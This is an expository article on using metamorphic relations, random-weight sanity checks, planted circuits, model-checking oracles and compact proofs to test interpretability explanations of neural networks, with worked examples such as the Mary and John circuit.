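Testers who can't tell whether a single result is right can sometimes tell how two results should be related. Few people know the value of e^0.3, but eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 for every a, so if a program computes eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. If it returns 1.345 and 0.745, neither number looks wrong, but their product is 1.002, so at least one is slightly off. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function to illustrate a metamorphic relation, a statement about how the results of two or more runs must relate.

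A relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a violation shows a fault, but a pass does not show that the program is correct. A program that computes 2ˣ also passes, because 2^0.3 × 2^−0.3 = 1, and so does one that always returns 1. Both fail a second relation, that the function's slope at any point equals its value there. The slope of 2ˣ is only 0.69 times its value, and the slope of a constant is 0. The only wrong function that satisfies both relations is −eˣ, which a tester could reject by checking that the results are positive.

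*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the technique. It observed that testers usually ignore a test that finds no error, although it can suggest further tests. One example is a program that looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Given 25, it correctly returns 6. The neighbours, 18 and 40, should therefore be at positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. Another example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network of two-way roads. Checking that a route is the shortest is difficult, but the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A.

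Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, note that programmers had already used equations like these to check numerical software. Chen and colleagues extended the idea to other relations, such as inequalities. For example, adding a word to a web search should not increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380.

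Exact relations don't work if results vary from run to run. Barr and colleagues credit Guderlei and Mayer with statistical metamorphic testing, which uses a statistical test to check the relation. Many interpretability experiments need this, because resampling ablation draws its replacement activations at random. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2.1 on average with one set of names and by 2.3 with another, each with a standard error of 0.1. The gap of 0.2 is only 1.4 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a violation. Testing 20 independent relations at the usual 5% level also carries a 64% chance of reporting at least one violation even if all 20 hold.

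### How many relations does it take?

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how close a set of relations comes to a full oracle. They gave computing students three hours of training and then 90 minutes per program to write relations for five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. The students produced 99 valid relations. Liu and colleagues tested these on thousands of mutants, copies of the programs with one deliberate error each, and scored the relations with

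(mutants caught by relations − mutants caught by crashes) / (mutants caught by a full oracle − mutants caught by crashes)

This has the same form as recovered loss, with crashes as the baseline. The full oracle was the correct version of each program.

| Program | Valid relations | Score with all relations | Average number needed for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 16 | 96% | 5 |
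| Simplifying a finite automaton | 16 | 103% | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 27 | 102% | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 22 | 118% | 3 |
| Set cover | 18 | 100% | 6 |

Scores can exceed 100% because the relations generate test inputs that the full oracle did not receive. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published code of two programs before the experiment began.

The variety of the relations mattered as well as their number. Four assessors grouped the relations that seemed similar to them, and Liu and colleagues compared sets with at most one relation per group against random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the varied sets caught significantly more mutants and did so more consistently.

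Five relations probably won't do as much for an explanation of a neural network. A mutant differs from the correct program by one small error, while a false explanation may be wrong throughout and still agree with the network on every sentence its author examined. The students also proposed 11 invalid relations, a tenth of the total. The trainers usually spotted these in less than a minute because they knew what each program should do. Nobody has a specification for the mechanism inside GPT-2 small, so an invalid relation could go unnoticed and cause a correct explanation to fail.

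### What a relation can constrain

In interpretability, researchers can apply relations to the model, to an explanation or to the method that generates explanations. A violation means something different in each case:

| What the relation constrains | Example | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | After "Mary" becomes "Anna" throughout, the answer should be "Anna" | The model does not follow the rule of the task |
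| The explanation of a changed input | The explanation should predict what the model does with the new sentence | The explanation is wrong or covers too little |
| The method that produces explanations | Scrambling the network's weights should change the explanation | The method does not depend on what the network learned |

A correct explanation also predicts the model's mistakes, so a tester has to run the model on the changed sentence instead of relying on the rules of English.

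For the Mary and John task, the proposed explanation is that the model gives the name that is not repeated. A simpler, false explanation is that it repeats the first name in the sentence. Both predict "Mary" for the original, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table assumes that the model gets every changed sentence right, as it nearly always does on sentences of this type:

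| Change | New sentence | Model's answer | Answer under "repeat the first name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename both people | When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Anna | Anna |
| Change the filler words | When Mary and John went to the office, John handed a book to | Mary | Mary |
| Swap the first two names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John |

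The first two changes do not reveal that the rule is false because neither affects the order of the names. Testing the rule on a thousand more pairs of names would not reveal it either.

More than one candidate rule passes all three tests. "Give the name that occurs only once" and "give the name that is not the subject of the last clause" agree on every sentence in the table. They differ on "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", where both names occur twice. If the model answered "Mary" as confidently as before, that would support the subject rule. If it became less confident, that would support the counting rule, even though any English speaker would say "Mary".

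### Relations on inner parts

These tests treat the model as a sealed box, so they can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers. Researchers can also state how activations should change. The published account of the Mary and John circuit implies, for example:

- **Rename both people.** The same heads should matter, and the name-mover heads should now attend to "Anna".
- **Swap the first two names.** The name-mover heads should attend to the fourth word of the sentence instead of the second.
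- **Transplant a signal.** Run the model on the same sentence with Mary as the giver, "Mary gave a drink to", and copy the output of the S-inhibition heads into the original run. The answer should move from "Mary" towards "John".

The transplant is an interchange intervention. Such interventions and causal scrubbing both count as metamorphic tests, because they relate the results of several runs.

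Inner relations can distinguish the two sorting programs from earlier. Both programs return the same sorted list for [3, 1, 4, 2], even after we swap its first two numbers. Mergesort also still produces [1, 3] and [2, 4] along the way. Quicksort, which uses the first number as its pivot, splits the rest into [1, 2] and [4] before the swap. After the swap, its pivot is 1 and all the other numbers fall into one group.

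But false explanations can pass these tests too. Suppose the S-inhibition heads send a signal that makes later heads avoid the second word of the sentence, and somebody claims instead that it makes them avoid the name "Mary". The transplant above gives the same result either way. To separate the two claims, a researcher could transplant the signal from "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" into the original sentence. A signal to avoid the second word would still push the model towards "John", while a signal to avoid the name "Anna" would favour neither "Mary" nor "John".

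The transplant would also succeed if the S-inhibition heads only passed on a signal from earlier heads, so it cannot support the claim that they detect the repetition themselves. If they did, changing the earlier heads' outputs should not change the S-inhibition heads' activations. An explanation that omits a group of heads can satisfy every relation about the heads it mentions, and only a test that ablates the rest of the model is likely to expose the omission.

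It therefore helps to vary the kind of change as well as the inputs. For example, swaps could not reveal that the component described earlier held 1/x instead of x, but doubling an activation would.

### A test of feature importance

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies relations to a different kind of explanation, which scores each input feature by its importance to a prediction. The paper compares two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well, perhaps for different reasons.

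Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models of six types on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of wine quality. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then changed feature values on 50 test inputs and checked five relations:

1. Changing a more important feature should move the prediction more than changing a less important one.
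2. If two models have the same top feature, changing it should move both predictions in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own than the other model is.
4. Changing a feature with almost no importance should make no real difference to the prediction or the explanation.
5. The effects of changing the top two features should be in proportion to their importance.

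The share of cases that violated each relation was:

| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order of importance | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | Almost no cases |
| 4. Unimportant features | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

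The figures for the first relation compare only the most and least important features. Across all features, the rank correlation between importance and effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, and about 0.3 for both on wine. Random importance scores gave a correlation of about 0. Both methods' scores therefore captured something real about the models, but their sizes were much less reliable than their order.

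A high violation rate does not necessarily mean the method is wrong, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's predicted house price rises with local income until income reaches a certain level, then stays flat, and one district's income is far above that level. SHAP compares the district's prediction with predictions for more typical incomes, so it reasonably gives income a high importance. Raising the district's income further does not change the prediction, which violates the first relation. The relation must hold if the importance score is a claim about sensitivity to small changes, but not if it is a claim about why the district's predicted price is above average.

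The third relation shows that a test can pass because it has almost no cases to check. With LIME, all 27 wine models had the same top feature on practically every input. Counting every pair of models, including those that agreed, therefore gave a perfect score. For this reason, Spieker and colleagues also report how often each relation applied, and warn that LIME may obscure real differences between the models.

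The study tested feature importance, not circuits. The candidate models included neural networks, but no neural network was accurate enough to enter either set. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations of language models would pass. The study's design is easier to apply to language models, especially its practice of reporting each relation separately next to the result for random explanations.

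### Scrambling the network

A network's weights contain what it learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of how it works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed this as a test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. In the paper's example, the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient explanation (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

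They randomised a real classifier's weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer while leaving the others intact. They also retrained the classifier on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data, although they did well on other measures. Their maps looked convincing but could not help debug the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

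However, a method can fail the test because the task is too easy to reveal a difference between trained and random networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. It probably failed earlier because an image with a single object leaves little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are.

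Passing a weight-randomisation test is also weak evidence by itself. The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it doesn't show that the method describes the network correctly. For example, a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and then highlighted random pixels, would pass because its map would change completely after every change to the weights.

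### Random transformers with good scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a short description of each of 100 features from each autoencoder, and an automated score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance.

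If the score measured what the network had learned, it should have dropped sharply when the weights were random. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the score fell almost to chance. So the score can detect a complete absence of structure, but it often fails to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

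Their explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the feature directions but not z, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover z. Since each word always enters the network as the same vector, features for single words can survive many random layers. One feature from a random version of Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "small". Its description, which mentioned adjectives of size, was fairly accurate even though the network had never learned anything about size.

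Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to describe. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, and that their objection is to treating a high average score as proof.

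Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own comparison on Pythia-1B. The trained model scored much higher on most tests that use labelled concepts, especially sparse probing, which tries to predict something like a person's profession from a few features. It scored only slightly higher on automated descriptions, even though they used a different scoring task. The random model scored better on one measure, targeted probe perturbation. They caution that such comparisons can be misleading, because probes on a random network start from a much lower accuracy.

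Chanin later concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should stop using two of the measures on which the trained model had done well, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. The best remaining evidence in the reply is sparse probing, which shows that some scores depend on what the network learned but does not answer the objection to the automated descriptions.

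Other studies have found scores that separate trained from random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder, and found almost none that met its criteria in three randomly initialised models. Randomising the dictionary instead of the network is a different test, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied to autoencoders for a trained model:

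| What was random | Score | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Qwen 3.5-4B | Feature discovery | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Network, Gemma 3-4B | Feature discovery | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Network, Mistral 7B | Feature discovery | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Dictionary, partly | Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Dictionary, partly | Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Dictionary, partly | Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

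Sparse probing distinguished a trained network from a random one, but hardly a trained dictionary from a partly random one. A good probing score is therefore evidence that the network has learned something about the concept, but much weaker evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own units.

Training could move each partly random direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can have a substantial component, 0.6, along something learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With directions fixed completely at random, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance that one kind of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The completely random dictionary still matched the trained one on sparse probing in one setting, at 0.70, so the case against probing is stronger than the case against causal editing.

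Some researchers now include such a check in their own work. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), which used an autoencoder to detect whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, added one in response to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. With the trained dictionary, the effect was 15.9 standard deviations from ordinary variation between training runs, compared with 16.4 for random directions. The paper therefore does not attribute the result to the trained features. It tried only one random dictionary, but one success is enough to show that the detection does not require a trained one.

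*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) ran a similar check on measures for image models. Only the paper's own matching scores and a measure called TAPAScore clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from both an untrained one and random activations. Another measure gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests a relation that might expose problems that description scores miss. If researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, a real feature should reappear. Features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 got high description scores but did not recur between training runs. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is real, since two runs can share the same bias, but a feature that depends on the random start is a poor basis for an explanation.

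### Passing without being right

An author can inflate an explanation's success rate by choosing the relations after seeing the results. Suppose somebody tries 20 changes to the Mary and John sentences, and an explanation predicts the model's response to 12 of them. Reporting only those 12 turns a success rate of 60% into 100%. The author may not intend to deceive, since each failed relation can seem badly designed in hindsight. The author can prevent this by listing the relations before running the tests and reporting all of them, with reasons for any that later seem invalid. Having somebody else write the relations is better still. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, relations from one to three students, depending on the program, were enough on average to reach 90% of the full oracle's advantage.

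A long list of relations can also seem more varied than it is. Ten relations that each change the names in a different way would all fail to reject the false explanation "repeat the first name". Readers can check for this by asking which plausible false explanation each relation would reject. A relation that would reject none adds very little.

Vague explanations are harder to catch. "These heads help the model keep track of people" fits any answer to any changed sentence, so no relation can contradict it. Similarly, the wine models' perfect score reflected a lack of cases to check. Before running the model, testers can require the explanation to predict a specific answer or a specific change in activation. They should count missing predictions separately from correct ones. If an explanation makes predictions for 5 of 20 changes and gets all 5 right, it has passed 5 tests and made no prediction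 for the other 15.

A change may also take the model too far from its usual inputs. If a tester replaces "store" with a string of random characters, GPT-2 small may stop predicting names altogether. A correct explanation of how it chooses between names would then seem to fail, and someone defending a false explanation could blame any violation on the strange input. Relations that predict only that the answer will change are especially easy to satisfy this way, since severe damage almost anywhere in the network will change the answer. Spieker and colleagues recognise the same risk in their study, where changing only one chemical property of a wine can describe a wine that does not exist.

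A simple precaution is to measure the model's performance on the changed inputs first. If GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 0.2 after a change to the filler words, the behaviour being explained would have nearly disappeared, and the test would provide little evidence about the explanation. For changes to activations, a tester can make an equally large change to components outside the explanation and see whether the model's answer changes just as much.

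Random weights are an extreme case, since a scrambled language model can't predict text. The way researchers scramble the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues tested random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, as well as the model's weights from before training. The models with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did on several measures, perhaps because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Researchers who compare the trained model only with the untrained one could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for evidence of learned features.

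## Planted mechanisms, second explanations, proofs and deliberate errors

Researchers can build a network around a mechanism they chose and check whether an interpretability method finds it. This gives them a specified oracle, which ordinary networks lack.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

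One of their programs is the one that Miller and colleagues later used to compare ablations, which computes the proportion of x's so far. On the input "xacx" the compiled network works in two steps:

1. An MLP marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To build the network, Tracr works out every value that each variable in the program can take and translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes the weights. Researchers therefore know what each component computes.

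The drawback of compiled networks is that they are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. A search method could do well on such a network just by ignoring the zeros, which would not help it with GPT-2.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained the compression to preserve both the final output and the output of every layer. The letter-counting network still worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A network that sorted numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The original network had a separate slot for each position a number could move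 to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. Compression had changed the mechanism, so the program was no longer an exact reference for checking explanations of the network.

### Training a network around a circuit

InterpBench instead trains a network from the start to use a chosen circuit. The basic method uses interchange interventions as training data. It makes the same swap in the program and the network, and penalises the network if their answers then differ.

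This leaves a loophole, because the training never swaps components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one component. That component could do so while two spare components output x and −x. These cancel, so the total is right, and swapping the planted component has exactly the predicted effect, but swapping either spare component also changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained by the basic method did have influential components outside the circuit. Their stricter version also swaps the spare components and penalises any change in the output. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. Of the collection's 86 models, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

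Even these planted circuits may not be the whole mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only components in the circuit had any effect, but with zero ablation some components outside it did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The difference may arise because the strict training still lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes.

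It is unclear how far results on planted circuits carry over to ordinary models. Some evidence suggests that the InterpBench models are realistic. In the layer that Gupta and colleagues examined, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. When they ablated the components that the ACDC search method had rejected, the change in accuracy also resembled the change in ordinary networks more than the change in Tracr's.

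But planting a circuit can change a model in ways that affect the results. ACDC beat subnetwork probing on the 16 main models (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison, on circuits found by hand, had not shown which was better. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients and ACDC does not, so the ranking may partly reflect how the models were made.

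Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small models, each of which runs a single algorithm, will not give faithful results on the largest language models. This is a reasonable presumption, but a method might fail on planted circuits for a reason that does not apply elsewhere, and the small gradients may be such a reason. Success carries over less well than failure, because an ordinary language model performs thousands of tasks with the same components and nobody arranged for its steps to line up with attention heads.

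### Exact answers about an environment

Some explanations that language models write about other systems also have a true oracle. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, consider a language model that explains the decisions of a policy, a program that chooses an action in each situation, such as which way to move on a slippery grid to reach an exit. A model checker works through every possible state of such an environment and calculates exact probabilities. If moving right gives at best an 80% chance of reaching the exit and moving down gives 60%, a language model that recommends moving down is wrong, and no human needs to judge its answer.

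Gross and Spieker tested three language models on seven small environments, including the grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a job-scheduling task. The questions included which action was best, how likely success was and whether a group of states contained a dead end. They selected up to 20 difficult cases for each type of question.

| Who answered | Difficult cases | Random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% | Not averaged |
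| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | Not averaged |
| Random answers | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% | 55% |

The smallest model did worse than random guessing only on the difficult cases. The best model's score ranged from 99% on the river-crossing puzzle to 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%.

This oracle is exact for facts about the environment, but it does not test claims about why the policy acted as it did. Suppose a policy moves right in every state, and a language model explains one such move by saying right is the safest direction. Even if that is true of the direction, the explanation is false, because the policy would have moved right anyway. Gross and Spieker therefore describe passing as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation. They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models in settings with no exact oracle. This assumes that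 performance on small puzzles carries over to those settings.

### Why a second explanation must be independent

In interpretability, the counterpart of a pseudo-oracle is a second explanation of the same behaviour, produced by another team or method. Agreement between the two explanations is stronger evidence the more independent they are.

Suppose two teams each describe the role of an attention head, and each is right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to give any of four wrong answers. If the teams work independently, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on the same wrong answer 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ¼). When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time (64/65). If the second team adopts the first team's answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

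Real cases fall somewhere in between, because two teams may use the same prompts and the same kind of ablation, or may have read the same earlier paper. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), a study of the tests for an air traffic control simulator, describes a similar worry about software, where a second implementation can contain the same fault as the original. But in the one part of the simulator where Canedo tried a second implementation, it caught exactly the same deliberate faults as well-designed checks based on fixed constants. Researchers therefore need to establish independence case by case.

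If two explanations conflict at the same level of detail, at least one of them is incomplete or incorrect, but the conflict doesn't show which.

### Agents that may remember the answer

Researchers increasingly test automated systems by using published explanations as the second version. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system, an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of a known circuit and 20 example prompts. For each component, the agent looked at initial results, proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments and repeated the process until it settled on a description. It could examine attention patterns, swap activations between prompts and read which tokens an intermediate state favoured. Claude then grouped the components by function.

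The answer key came from six published analyses, each covering a circuit of 8 to 64 attention heads. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one, and a match to the right group counted as correct. Haklay and colleagues analysed every circuit three times and grouped each set of results five times, which took 6,382 tool calls. They judged the agent competitive with the human experts, though it rarely matched them perfectly. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one attempt did about as well, which suggests that the agent's extra experiments added little to its score.

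One reason is that Claude already knew at least one of the answers. Asked about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their published roles. This was easy to miss because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. In other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone. The way answers were matched makes guessing easier. The published analysis of the Greater-Than task has only two groups, so a judge choosing between them at random would be right about half the time.

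To see how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results by mixing them with a shuffled copy:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

If the agent were only reciting from memory, noise would make little difference. Performance on the Mary and John task fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. Below that level, performance barely changed, which is consistent with both memory and competent reading of noisy data. Suppose the original gives "Mary" a score of 0.9 and the shuffle moves that score to "the". With α at 0.6, "Mary" gets about 0.36 and "the" about 0.54. If the shuffle picks a different wrong word for each prompt, an agent could still notice that the right name always scores well.

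The published answers also had problems. An earlier paper had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that accurately reported this behavior could lose marks for disagreeing with the answer key. However, the head might behave differently in the Mary and John task than in general text, so the figure casts doubt on the label as a general description but does not show that it is wrong for the task.

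As an alternative that needs no published answer, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, the swap should make little difference. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
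|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups did better than random ones on every task, which gives them some independent support. But the measure doesn't use the descriptions, so a correct grouping would get the same score even if every description were wrong. A correct grouping could also score badly if two heads did the same job but read their inputs from different directions in the residual stream, because neither would then work in the other's place. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

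### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A more demanding way to test an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, without any understanding of how it works. An explanation should make it possible to prove a similar result with less computation.

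Their explanation was that the single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. With the input [5, 9, 8, 2], the 9 gets about 77% of the attention, and the model outputs 9.

The explanation shortens the proof by ruling out some possibilities. For instance, Gross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if the model is right when the smaller numbers are all 5s and when they are all 2s, it is also right when they are a mixture, so the proof can skip the mixtures. Where the explanation does not specify what a part of the model does, the proof assumes the worst value that part could take. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". Other ablations replace the part with zero, an average or a random sample.

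| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Use the model's structure and skip mixtures | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but combine worst cases naively | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 models. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because they relied on more worst-case assumptions. The last two rows differ in how they avoid assuming impossible combinations. Suppose the model's margin of victory is f + g. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is 0, and when y is 2, f is 0 and g is 10, so the total is always 10. A proof that minimizes f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0, because it uses y = 2 for f and y = 1 for g at the same time. Moving the part of g that depends on y into f avoids this and needs little extra computation.

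The result is sound as a claim about performance. If V is the program that calculates the guarantee, θ the model's weights and π the explanation, then

V(θ, π) ≤ true accuracy of θ, for every π

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, stress that the guarantee has to hold even when the explanation is false. If an explanation includes the claim that the model is 99% accurate, V cannot use that claim without checking it against the weights. A false explanation can therefore produce a useless guarantee, such as "at least 0%", but never one higher than the model's true accuracy.

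The proof is still not a sound oracle for explanations. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation, so the guarantee is evidence about the explanation only when it is considered together with the length of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the tightness of the bound as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and the compactness of the proof as a measure of its simplicity. But these measures don't determine whether a 95% guarantee that takes 34 million operations is better than a 70% guarantee that takes 2 million. A proof also checks only the structure it uses, so adding a false claim about what a component represents would not change the guarantee if the calculation didn't depend on that claim.

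Proofs can help when two explanations disagree. Two research teams had published contradictory explanations of networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which accounts for findings from both teams, and turned it into a proof. The proof constructs an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the right answer leads in that network, and bounds how much the real network can differ. If the idealised lead is 3 and the difference can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must be right.

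For 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, about three times faster than trying every input. Neither of the earlier explanations yielded a useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the new explanation captures more of the mechanism, at least in the networks where it worked. The earlier explanations' failure is weaker evidence against them, because a better proof might have derived a stronger guarantee from the same ideas.

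### Why proofs scale poorly

A true explanation can fail to produce a useful guarantee because worst-case bounds on small errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues found that one product of four matrices in their model was very close to a simple pattern. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. The real errors mostly did not reinforce each other, but nobody had a short explanation for why.

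Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound of the form

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

where εₗ is the possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and eₗ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, more than 4,000 times the error of a single layer. The actual error could still be tiny.

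Another obstacle is that researchers had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to generate one, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers at once. The method gave informative bounds for a single MLP layer of a small story-writing model, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, so it seems possible to reduce the error.

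Some researchers instead prove that an explanation agrees with the network over a limited range of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) do this for sparse autoencoders and similar replacements for parts of a language model. Replacing one word with a synonym could change many of the strongest features, and in GPT-2's autoencoders about 11 of the top 20 remained on average. They therefore took a sentence with all its synonym replacements, enclosed the activations in a continuous region, and calculated the largest possible difference between the autoencoder's output and the original activations anywhere in that region.

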